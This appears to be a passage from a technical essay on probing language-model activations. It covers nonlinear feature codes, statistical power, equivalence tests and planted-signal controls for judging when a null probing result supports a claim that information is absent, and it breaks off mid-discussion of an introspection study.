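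A small classifier in a puzzle from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, uses a code of this kind. The classifier detects eight properties of short texts. Logistic regressions on one of its hidden layers have an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties, but 0.487 for the eighth, whether the text mentions a country. A probe with its own hidden layer gets 0.987 for "country". The classifier stores "country" on nearly the same axis as "food". The sign of the projection onto this axis shows whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. The squared projection alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976, although the two labels are almost independent in the data.

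This feature was hidden on purpose for the puzzle, but networks can also learn such codes in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and others on small recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells, so the distance from the centre gives the position.

Testing for squared codes in a full residual stream takes a lot of computation, because 4,000 coordinates have about 8 million squares and pairwise products. Reducing the vectors to their first 12 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, leaves 78 such terms. But the test would then miss a signal outside those 12 directions, so a null result applies only to them.

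### Circles and spirals

Some features span several directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They found the circles by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a small number of directions.

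To read the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they trained a linear probe with two outputs. With the days numbered α = 0 to 6, the targets were

cos(2πα / 7) and sin(2πα / 7)

They then moved a vector's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. The circle is also visible in late layers, including layer 30 of Mistral's 32.

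Whether a linear probe fails on a circle depends on the labels. Suppose a researcher numbers the days from 0 to 6 and trains a linear regression to predict that number from the two circle coordinates. Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale, so the best regression explains only 66% of the variance. A seven-way linear classifier on the same coordinates could be perfect, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the other six. A linear classifier for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" could not be perfect, because other days lie between those three on the circle. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, two-dimensional subspace.

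Numbers have a more complicated code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers up to 99. They modelled each number's vector as a combination of a straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle make a helix. A linear probe for a number's size can use the line, and a probe for whether it is even can use the circle that repeats every 2. A regression on the last digit would fail partly for the same reason as the regression on the days, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle that repeats every 10.

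They tested this model by inserting its prediction for the number a into a prompt that contained a different number, then measuring how much the score of the correct answer to a + b rose. These are the results at the best layer for each method:

| What replaced the original vector | Rise in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real vector for a | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 |
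| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix, which combines the line and circles, has nine terms, the same number as the polynomial, but it recovered 86% of the full effect while the polynomial recovered 37%. So a researcher who suspects a nonlinear code also has to guess its form, and a wrong guess can miss most of the signal. The helix did worse than principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, which suggests that number vectors have structure the helix doesn't capture.

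Neither of these studies overturned a published null result. They show that real models use codes that some reasonable linear probes would read badly.

### A syntax probe that improved with different training

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The cat meows for dinner", "The" is linked to "cat" and "cat" to "meows", so "The" is two steps from "meows". The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix B that transforms the word vectors so that the distances between them match the number of steps in the tree:

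D = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced this with a radial-basis distance, which levels off for words that are far apart:

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−D² / 2σ²)

The new probe has the same number of trained parameters as the old one. On the final layer of multilingual BERT, it recovered more of the correct links in all six languages tested, with an average gain of 4.2 percentage points. The score rose from 57.96% to 62.77% in English and from 48.52% to 56.96% in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least some syntactic information nonlinearly.

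The formula does not support that conclusion. For any fixed B, d rises whenever D rises, so the order of the distances stays the same. With σ = 1, for example, ordinary distances of 1, 2 and 3 become squared distances of 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98. The tree-building method joins the closest words first and uses only that order. Ordinary distances computed with the radial-basis probe's matrix would therefore produce identical trees. The gain must come from finding a better B, which is a linear transformation.

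White and colleagues suggest this could happen because d levels off, so training depends mostly on close pairs of words, which matter most for finding direct links. They also penalized large weights. On a rank correlation over all pairs of words, the new probe did better in three languages and worse in the other three, as one would expect from this explanation. So the linear probe had missed recoverable syntax because of how it was trained.

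The size of the gain elsewhere is unclear. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the method from its description and built a different radial-basis probe. On the last layer, their probe beat the linear probe by 3.1 points for BERT but only 0.7 for its larger version.

### Face identity in monkey brains

In all the cases so far, the evidence that information was present came from analysing the same vectors in another way. In neuroscience, such evidence can come from a separate instrument. Brain researchers also train classifiers on patterns of activity, often from fMRI scans, which track blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel combines the activity of very many neurons.

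*Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compares fMRI scans with recordings from individual neurons in macaques' face patches, areas of the brain that respond to faces. According to the science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), the monkeys saw pictures of five men. Classifiers could use the scans of any face patch to identify which way a face was pointing, but not whose face it was. Yet neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain carried very strong information about identity. The contrast was most striking in a patch called AL, whose neurons encode both direction and identity.

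Dubois and colleagues' explanation is that neurons with similar responses to identity are only weakly clustered, so opposing signals cancel within a voxel. Suppose a voxel averages 10,000 neurons, and each responds one unit more strongly to one of two faces. If every neuron's preference is random, the average typically differs between the faces by only 1/√10,000 = 0.01 units. If 60% of the neurons prefer the same face, the difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units, twenty times as large, even though each neuron distinguishes the faces equally well in both cases.

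Researchers can record every coordinate of a transformer's vectors, so they lose information before probing only if they discard it, most commonly by averaging over tokens. If a property raises a coordinate at some positions and lowers it equally at others, the two effects cancel in the average, and no probe trained on the average can recover the signal.

### What was wrong in each case

| What was wrong | Case | What failed, or would fail | What worked |
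|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Othello | Black or white | Mine or yours |
| Label | Days of the week | One number from 0 to 6 | A cosine and a sine |
| Type of probe | Sign and size, and the "country" puzzle | Weighted sum | Squared projection |
| Probe training | Syntax in multilingual BERT | Ordinary distance | Distance that levels off |
| Measurement | Face identity | Brain scans | Recordings from single neurons |

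The categories overlap, because a nonlinear probe also recovered the Othello board state with the original labels. But the relative labels describe the model's representation more simply, and Nanda found them by looking at neurons, which the nonlinear probe's high score gave no reason to do.

If a probe may have failed because of its labels, a researcher can split the data by another variable, such as whose turn it is in a game, and train a separate probe on each part. If these probes succeed where the combined one failed, the model's encoding depends on that variable. If the probe itself may be at fault, the researcher can keep the vectors and labels and try a squared term, a hidden layer or a different loss. Neither approach helps if the measurement lost the information, because the data-processing inequality rules out recovering it from the recorded values. The researcher then has to record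 the activity again with a different readout.

### How often failures mislead

These cases show that a probe can miss information that is present, but not how often this happens. Reversals are surprising, so people publish them, while a researcher who retests a null result and gets another null has much less to report. Ten known reversals could come from 20 retested null results, an error rate of 50%, or from 2,000, an error rate of 0.5%.

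Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2. The circles for days, months and years were among the 28 groups that scored highest on their measure of multi-dimensional structure. They write that it is unclear why they didn't find more features they could interpret. Such features may be rare, or the method may miss most of them, and the available counts don't show which.

The survey by Lee and colleagues includes a table with twelve rows of evidence for linear codes and five for curved or other nonlinear codes. This ratio mostly reflects what researchers tested, since they look for linear codes far more often. Another row lists a failure to find a linear code in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose words rarely occur together in text, such as a company and its chief executive. Another label or probe might recover those relations, or there might be no accessible information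 to find.

To estimate the error rate, researchers would need to choose a list of null results before anyone knew which would be overturned. They would then retest all of them with the same set of labels, probes and readouts, and publish every outcome.

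## Could the experiment have detected the signal?

A failed probe is evidence against a signal only if the probe would probably have succeeded had the signal been there. That probability is the power of the experiment, and researchers can calculate it beforehand. Power depends on the size of the test set, because random error in a small one can hide a real effect. It also depends on the size of the training set, because a probe trained on too few examples can score near chance where one trained on more would do well.

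### How far a useless probe strays from 0.5

If a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, its AUC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂))

With two positives and two negatives, the six equally likely orderings give AUCs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which have a standard deviation of √(5/48), or about 0.323. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) notes that this spread doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed but does assume independent examples.

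A one-sided test at the 5% level counts the probe as a success if its AUC is more than 1.645σ₀ above 0.5. A true AUC exactly at that cut-off would pass only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, the true AUC has to be another 0.842σ₀ higher. So the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect with 80% probability, is about

AUC = 0.5 + 2.49σ₀

| Test examples | σ₀ | Cut-off | Smallest AUC detected 80% of the time |
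|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per class | 0.082 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 50 per class | 0.058 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 in one class, 90 in the other | 0.097 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 200 per class | 0.029 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 500 per class | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The third row has as many examples as the second, but the rare class limits what they can show. For two equal classes, the formula also runs backwards:

total test examples ≈ 2.06 / (AUC − 0.5)²

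Detecting a true AUC of 0.55 takes about 820 test examples, and detecting 0.525 takes four times as many.

An AUC of 0.5 doesn't always mean that the scores are unrelated to the labels. In the sign-and-size example, where the large cases lie at −3 or 3 and the small ones at −1 or 1, the measured AUC for size is the share of large cases that lie at 3. With 50 cases per class, that share has a standard deviation of 0.071 and passes the cut-off 10% of the time instead of 5%. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) derives the spread of the measured AUC under this broader hypothesis, that the true AUC is 0.5 but the two classes may have different score distributions.

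### The effect has to be fixed in advance

*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) warns that power calculated from the observed result adds no information, because it is only the p-value in another form. Any result exactly at the 5% cut-off has an "observed power" of 50%, whatever the sample size. The auditor who got an AUC of 0.55 on a hundred sentences therefore learns nothing beyond the p-value by calculating that the test had 22% power to detect an AUC of 0.55.

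A useful power calculation starts from the smallest effect that would matter, as an equivalence test does. An auditor might worry about a true AUC of 0.60, for example. The test had a 53% chance of detecting an AUC that high, so the null result is only weak evidence against it.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) recommends using already measured variance to draw up a table of minimum detectable effects before using any computing time. In one of the paper's experiments on how models refuse requests, the table showed that a larger run would not help, because the outcome was already at its ceiling and more data would not have narrowed the confidence interval enough.

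Reblitz-Richardson also warns against comparing two effects by asking which clears the minimum detectable effect. A researcher who wants to claim that a signal drops between layers has to test the difference itself. Suppose a probe scores 0.61 at layer 16 and 0.58 at layer 24, with 50 test examples per class. Only the first score passes the cut-off of 0.595, so it looks as if the signal disappears, but the scores differ by only 0.03. The standard deviation of that difference would be about 0.08 if errors at the two layers were independent, and about 0.03 even if they had a correlation of 0.86.

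### When only some inputs carry the signal

Scores may be weak because most of the inputs contain no evidence about the label, which has little to do with the model. Hai and Li studied this problem and developed a theory that describes the vectors.

- A share α of the texts is marked, meaning that it contains evidence of the label, such as "he" or "she". Marked texts form two clusters of the same shape, one for each label.
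- The remaining texts are neutral. They form a third cluster halfway between the other two, and their labels are random.
- The separation s is the distance between the centres of the two marked clusters, measured in standard deviations within a cluster.

AUC compares a random positive example with a random negative one. Both are marked with probability α², exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither is marked with probability (1 − α)². Two marked examples have average scores s apart, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so they are in the right order with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If only one is marked, the gap is half as large. If neither is, the order is random. Adding these up gives the best possible AUC:

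AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here is the sum for a separation of 8 with 30% of the texts marked:

| Marked texts in the pair | Probability of such a pair | Chance of the right order | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| One | 0.42 | 0.998 | 0.419 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.500 | 0.245 |
| Total | | | 0.754 |

With 10% marked, the total falls to 0.59. The clusters are just as far apart in both cases, so the model represents the property equally well. Hai and Li prove that under these assumptions no other classifier, even a nonlinear one, can do better.

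### Where the short formula breaks down

The exact law and σ₀ together give a detection threshold, the smallest share of marked texts at which even the best probe would pass the test with a given probability. Hai and Li also offer a short formula for it, where n is the number of test examples and z is 2.49 for a 5% test with 80% power:

α* ≈ 2.05z / (s√n)

For 100 test examples and a separation of 8, this gives 6.4%, while the exact law gives 15.7%. At 6.4%, the best possible AUC is only 0.56, and the power is 28% instead of 80%.

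The short formula fails because it assumes that the chance of ordering a pair correctly keeps rising in proportion to s. For a pair with one marked text, it would put that chance 1.13 above one half at a separation of 8, though a probability can never be more than 0.5 above one half. The error in the sample size is even larger:

| Share marked (s = 8) | Best possible AUC | Test examples needed, exact law | Test examples needed, short formula |
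|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 32 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 230 | 41 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 875 | 162 |

Hai and Li restrict the short formula to weak effects in their theorem, and they note in their results section that above a separation of about 6 the threshold no longer depends on s. Their step-by-step procedure for auditors uses the exact law. But their abstract gives the short formula without the restriction, and every separation in their main tests on language models was above 8. They also write that with 300 examples, 5 to 6% of the texts must be marked, which is the threshold for 50% power. Under the exact law, 80% power requires about 9%.

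### The tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the theory for gender, race, religion and age on BERT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and four sizes of GPT-2. For each attribute, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman", plus 680 neutral sentences about a "person" or "individual" with random labels. They averaged the token vectors at the middle layer and trained logistic regressions on the averages.

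When every sentence had a marker, all 24 combinations of model and property had an AUC of 1.000, although the measured separations ranged from 8.3 to 39.8. Perfect scores therefore can't be used to rank models. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The law predicted a maximum of about 0.755, and Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the small number of training examples.

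They then predicted each model's AUC at nine different shares of marked text, using only the separation measured on marked sentences. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048. This test is weaker than it sounds, because at such large separations the law reduces to 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2 for every model, and the measured separation hardly affects the prediction. The experiment confirms that neutral texts dilute the score as the law predicts, in data where Hai and Li set the share of neutral texts themselves.

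Three further results affect the planning of a probing experiment:

- **Trained probes need more signal than the threshold suggests.** On synthetic data, the share of marked texts at which trained probes succeeded half the time was 2 to 2.5 times the predicted one, because the theory assumes the best possible probe.
- **Nonlinear probes had less power.** At 300 examples, linear probes passed the test in 69 of 72 settings. Probes with one hidden layer passed in 53, and a kernel method in 46.
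- **Real text is rarely neutral.** A gender probe trained on marked sentences scored unmarked sentences about stereotypically male and female jobs with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. Counting words like "she" can therefore understate how much of a corpus carries the signal.

Hai and Li also probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT with 30% of the sentences marked. The last layer was never the best. The best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUC, though some of that gap may come from choosing the layer by its score. A drop this small matters when the signal is weak. If the true AUC is 0.60 at a middle layer and 0.54 at the last, detecting the signal takes about 200 test examples at the middle layer and 1,300 at the last. A study with 400 would probably detect the signal at the middle layer and report a null result at the last, even though the signal is present at both.

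### Cross-validation widens the spread

Researchers with few labels often use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, train five probes that each leave out one part, and score every example with the probe that didn't train on it. All the examples then count as test examples, but σ₀ is smaller than the result's actual standard deviation.

Suppose a sample is split into halves A and B, and the vectors have a single coordinate of pure noise. In each half, the coordinate will by chance be slightly higher on average for one of the labels. If that is the same label in both halves, the probe trained on each half does well on the other, and if not, both probes do badly. The two test results are therefore positively correlated, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging independent results would.

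Hai and Li measured the effect by running their whole procedure on random vectors. The AUC's standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, and a test with a nominal 5% error rate gave false positives 7 to 11% of the time. They therefore multiplied σ₀ by 1.4, which lowered the false positive rate to 1.7 to 4.1%. To keep the same power, a researcher then needs 1.4² = 1.96 times as many examples.

With 100 labelled sentences, the factor of 1.4 raises the smallest detectable AUC from 0.64 to about 0.70. Training on 50 sentences and testing once on the other 50 gives 0.71, so by this calculation cross-validation makes the test only slightly more sensitive. Its advantage is that each probe trains on 80 sentences instead of 50.

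Hai and Li also repeated the cross-validation with five random splits of the same data. When they treated the five results as independent and divided σ₀ by √5, the false positive rate rose to between 22% and 37%. A new split reuses the same sentences, so it can't make up for a small sample.

How a researcher combines the folds matters less. *On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* (2019) notes that calculating an AUC within each fold and averaging the results gives more variance than pooling all the scores, because it compares fewer pairs. With 50 examples per class in five folds, averaging uses 500 of the 2,500 pairs. But for a useless probe with independent folds, the standard deviation of the AUC would rise only from 0.058 to 0.059.

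The factor of 1.4 comes from one procedure, so other studies should measure their own by rerunning their whole procedure on shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does something similar, putting 100 randomly reinitialised models through the same ten-fold cross-validation as the trained one. The number of repetitions limits how small the p-value can be. If the trained model beats all 100 reinitialised models, the p-value is about 1 in 101, or 0.01. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the 5% significance level among them needs a p-value of about 0.004, which no result could reach with only 100 reinitialised models.

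### Sentences that share a template

All of these formulas count independent examples. A thousand sentences made from 100 templates are not a thousand independent examples, because a probe that misjudges one sentence from a template will probably misjudge others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of examples in each group and ρ is the correlation between two examples in the same group. Dividing the total number of examples by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. The formula is exact for averages and a reasonable approximation for AUC when each template has only one label.

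| Templates | Sentences per template | Total sentences | Design effect (ρ = 0.3) | Equivalent independent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 30.7 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3.7 | 2,703 |

In the first row, the smallest detectable AUC is 0.59, compared with 0.55 for a thousand independent sentences. Ten times as many templates would give ten times the information, but ten times as many sentences from the same templates would hardly help. If each template appears with both labels, as in Hai and Li's pairs, the design effect can overstate the loss of information, because whatever the two sentences share cancels when the probe compares them.

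*Before the Choice* generated 4,800 test prompts as 300 families of 16 variants and treated the family as the unit of analysis. Planning for a follow-up experiment revealed a subtler form of dependence. In each pair of prompts, the correct answer was one of two options in the first prompt and the other option in the second. The original baseline for a useless probe was getting both right a quarter of the time. But a probe that had no information about the answer and always switched between the options would get both right half the time and both wrong the other half. Simulations exposed the problem before any data were collected, and the paper changed its measure to accuracy on single prompts, with a baseline of 50%. Accuracy was 52.1% across 141 families (p = 0.18).

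### More coordinates than training examples

A large test set measures precisely how well a trained probe performs, but not how well it would have performed with more training data. This is a serious problem when the vectors have thousands of coordinates.

Suppose that two clusters are one standard deviation apart (s = 1) in a space with d coordinates, with independent noise of equal size in each. The best possible AUC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. Now build a simple probe whose weights are the average positive training vector minus the average negative one. Both averages contain sampling error in every coordinate, including those that carry no signal, and each error adds noise to the probe's score. With n training examples split evenly between the labels, the probe achieves a separation of only about

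s / √(1 + 4d/(ns²))

| Coordinates | Training examples | Probe's true AUC | Test examples needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 500 | 0.55 | 860 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 | 110 |
| 4,000 | 50,000 | 0.73 | 39 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.75 | 33 |

An experiment with 4,000 coordinates, 500 training sentences and 100 test sentences would miss this signal about four times in five. The last row shows why reducing the vectors to a few principal components can help so much, though it assumes that the 12 remaining coordinates contain the whole signal.

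The same sampling errors can make a useless signal look strong if a researcher measures separation on the training data. For 300 examples with 768 coordinates and no true separation, Hai and Li's simplest estimate was 3.24, which would imply an AUC of 0.99. The estimate squares the difference between the cluster averages, so errors in either direction make it larger. Hai and Li got 0.50 by estimating the difference separately on two halves of the data and multiplying the two estimates, so that independent errors could cancel.

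Overfitting may have caused the null result in *Before the Choice*. The researchers trained the final probes on 3,480 prompts, using vectors with 5,376 coordinates. During development, auxiliary probes for other steps along the same paths were right 80 to 93% of the time on their training data but only 24 to 31% of the time on new families. A larger test set would not have fixed this problem. The researchers say that the gap doesn't establish a single cause.

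### How much training data is enough

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to calculate how much data a probing study needs. The researcher first runs a small pilot that compares two set-ups, such as two models, and takes half the difference in accuracy. The researcher then uses learning theory to find how many training examples would guarantee that each probe comes within that margin of the best possible accuracy.

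The guarantee depends on how many different probes the weights allow, and Zhu and colleagues seem to have miscounted them. A probe with D + 1 weights, each with 2³² possible values, can take (2³²)^(D+1) forms, but they used 2³² × (D + 1). For vectors with 4,096 coordinates and a margin of 0.05, the guarantee requires 40,000 training examples by their count and about 73 million by the correct one. The theory they chose is therefore far too conservative to be useful here.

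Their power simulations don't depend on that count. They repeatedly drew test sets of different sizes and recorded how often a standard test found a difference between two probes. On a past-or-present tense task, 1,024 test examples were too few to distinguish BERT from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, but 4,096 were enough. The smaller size is typical of many probing studies, and it would have produced a null result despite a real difference of roughly three points.

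The most thorough later work is by Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on 20 models with 32 to 1 million labels, for six tasks such as telling true statements from false ones. They built the examples in pairs that share every word except those that decide the label, because on many public datasets a probe can succeed from the words alone with very few labels. With few labels, every Qwen2.5 model was near chance on the truth task. The error, 1 − AUC, then fell towards a floor:

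error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of training labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and B is a constant for the task, type of probe and family of models. For a probe that reads all layers of a Qwen2.5 model on the truth task, B is 3,400 and the floor is 0.15 × N^(−0.22). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.53 with 100 labels, 0.68 with 1,000 and 0.86 with 10,000. Detecting an AUC of 0.53 would take more than 2,000 test examples, and detecting 0.68 would take fewer than 70. These figures are rough because the formula's typical error on this task was 0.03.

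The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, while the largest, with 72 billion, needed only 240. Larger models generally have longer vectors, which alone should make them need more labels. But the number of examples the simple probe needs depends on d/s², so better separation of the property (a larger s) may more than make up for the extra coordinates (a larger d). A null result from a few hundred labels is therefore much weaker evidence about a small model than about a large one.

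The number of labels needed also depends on the type of probe. Wu and Wei's simpler probe, which reads the last token at one layer, had 3,584 weights in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 100,352 for the all-layer probe. It approached its floor with fewer labels in every family. For the truth task in the 32-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe was the better choice only above about 9,100 labels.

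A researcher can check whether the probe has too little training data by fitting it on a quarter, a half and all of the training set, and scoring it on the same test examples each time. If the score is still rising at the full size, the null result may disappear with more labels. A flat curve near chance is harder to interpret, because Wu and Wei's curves also start out flat. In their formula, going from 32 to 100 labels in the half-billion-parameter model improves the AUC by less than 0.01, although the same probe eventually reaches 0.82.

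## How can a null result support a claim of absence?

A null result supports a claim of absence only if the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. A score that isn't significantly different from chance may be merely inconclusive. An equivalence test accounts for random error in the test set. Positive controls, which are signals known to be present, can reveal other problems with the experiment, such as a badly chosen readout or a probe with too little training data.

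### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the true AUC is 0.5 and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, so the researcher needs evidence to claim that it isn't. The steps are:

1. Before seeing any results, fix a margin, the largest departure from 0.5 that would be too small to matter. With a margin of 0.05, the range is 0.45 to 0.55.
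2. Score the probe on held-out data and calculate the standard error (SE) of its AUC.
3. Check that the observed AUC plus 1.645 SE is below 0.55.
4. Check that the observed AUC minus 1.645 SE is above 0.45.
5. Claim absence, within this margin, only if both checks pass.

Each check is a one-sided test at the 5% level. The lower limit matters because reversing the scores turns an AUC of 0.40 into 0.60, so a reliable 0.40 carries as much information as a reliable 0.60.

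Suppose a probe gets an AUC of 0.52. That is close enough to 0.5 that the formula for the spread of a useless probe's AUC is a good approximation to the standard error of this probe's AUC.

| Test examples per class | SE | p-value against 0.5 | Observed AUC ± 1.645 SE | Within 0.45 to 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.37 | 0.42 to 0.62 | No |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.24 | 0.47 to 0.57 | No |
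| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.06 | 0.50 to 0.54 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.51 to 0.53 | Yes |

None of the first three scores is statistically significant, but only the third supports a claim of absence. The fourth is significantly above chance but too small to matter by the standard set in advance.

For two equal classes and N test examples in total, the standard error is about 1/√(3N). With a margin of 0.05, no result can pass both checks unless N is above about 360, even if the observed AUC is exactly 0.5. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true AUC is 0.5, the researcher needs

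total test examples ≈ 2.85 / margin²

or about 1,140 for a margin of 0.05. An auditor with a hundred sentences can't claim absence at this margin whatever the score.

An understated standard error can lead to false claims of absence here, rather than the false discoveries it produces in an ordinary test. If the scores in the third row came from cross-validation and the researcher multiplied the standard error by 1.4, the upper limit would rise from 0.541 to 0.5497 and the claim would only just hold.

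The test also bounds only the trained probe's score, and a probe trained on too few examples can score far below the best possible one.

### Planting a signal

One way to find out what the whole experiment can detect is to add an artificial signal to the same vectors:

1. Shuffle the labels, which removes any real relation between them and the vectors.
2. Pick a random direction. Shift the vectors with one label along it and those with the other label the opposite way, so that the two groups end up s standard deviations apart.
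3. Repeat the entire procedure, including scaling, training, any search over layers, and the final test.
4. Do this many times at several values of s, and record how often the probe succeeds.

For the simple probe described earlier, which uses the difference between the two average vectors, the expected results can be calculated. These are for 4,000 coordinates, 500 training examples and 50 test examples per class:

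| Planted separation (s) | Best possible AUC | Expected AUC of the probe | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | Over 99% |

A null result from this experiment is good evidence against a signal with a separation of 2 or more, but very weak evidence against a signal with a separation of 1. The planted signal should come in several strengths, because a researcher who planted only the strongest would correctly report that the method works, but readers would not learn that it misses weaker signals most of the time.

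When the probe averages over tokens, the researcher should plant the signal before averaging. If only one token in 20 carries the signal and the noise is independent across tokens, averaging divides the signal's shift by 20 but the noise by only √20, so the separation falls by a factor of about 4.5.

A planted control only shows that the probe can detect signals of the same form as the planted one. If the planted signal is a shift along one direction, detecting it doesn't show that the probe would find a property stored as a distance from zero, like "country" in the BlueDot puzzle.

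The same idea works for measurements other than probes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether a model's loss is unusually flat along certain directions in its weights. The fitted exponent is 2 for an ordinary minimum and higher for a flatter one. It was 4.00 for a planted flat direction and between 2.000 and 2.002 for the directions being tested. Without the planted direction, a reader might suspect that the fitting procedure always returns 2.

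A natural positive control is a property that the layer is known to encode. For a late layer, whether a noun is singular or plural is a reasonable choice, because linear probes can decode inflection at every depth. The control should use the same readout, the same type of probe and the same number of examples. It will often be much easier to decode than the property being tested, but a researcher can make it harder by randomly flipping some of the labels in both the training and the test data. If the two classes are equally common and a share f of the labels is flipped, a perfect probe has an expected AUC of only 1 − f. Flipping 40% of the labels therefore limits the expected AUC to 0.60.

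### From linear to nonlinear probes

To claim that a property isn't accessible to simple probes in general, a researcher needs to try several kinds, starting with the simplest. Each more complex probe needs its own planted signal, of the kind it is meant to find.

| Probe | What it adds | Signal to plant |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on one token or an average | Finds a difference between average vectors | A shift along one direction |
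| Attention probe | Finds a signal at a token whose position varies | The same shift, at one randomly chosen token |
| Logistic regression with squares and products of the leading principal components | Finds distances from zero and combinations of two coordinates | A wider spread for one label, with the same average |
| Probe with one hidden layer | Finds more general curved boundaries | Two classes that lie on alternating arcs of a circle |
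| The model's own later layers, trained further | Finds codes that those layers can use | A signal added before those layers run |

EleutherAI's *Attention probes* proposes replacing pooling with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The probe multiplies each token's vector by a learned query to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted sum. This way, a signal at a single token can keep most of its strength. Choi and colleagues used the approach in the last row on their speech model.

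Each probe also needs a control with shuffled labels, because success with a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the model, as the LessWrong post *Linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues. A more expressive probe's failure should rule out more, but only if the probe has enough training data. With 300 examples, Hai and Li's nonlinear probes missed signals that linear ones found. The planted signals show whether a more expressive probe's failure is strong evidence or the result of too few labels.

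A researcher who tries five probes and will report a signal if any of them succeeds has to correct for five tests, for instance by setting the p-value threshold for each at 0.01. Claiming absence needs no such correction if all five must pass an equivalence test, because a single failure would block the claim.

### A null result about what models report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) combines an equivalence test with two positive controls to support a null result about what language models say about themselves. Ferrara altered the internal activations of eight open-weight models while they processed ordinary benchmark questions, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. In matched sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything. The study includes more than 78,000 measurements.

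| What Ferrara measured | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers, two models with the most data | AUC 0.5007 | 0.5 |
| Answers of a model trained to report such changes | 100 of 100 correct with a change, 100 of 100 without | 50% |
| Linear probe where the change was made, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% correct | 50% |
| Linear probe where the change was made, Mistral-7B | 75.0% correct | 50% |
| Linear probes four and eight layers later, both models | No errors on 48 test vectors | 50% |

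For yes-or-no answers, the AUC depends only on how often the model says yes:

AUC = 0.5 + (share of yes after a change − share of yes after a sham) / 2

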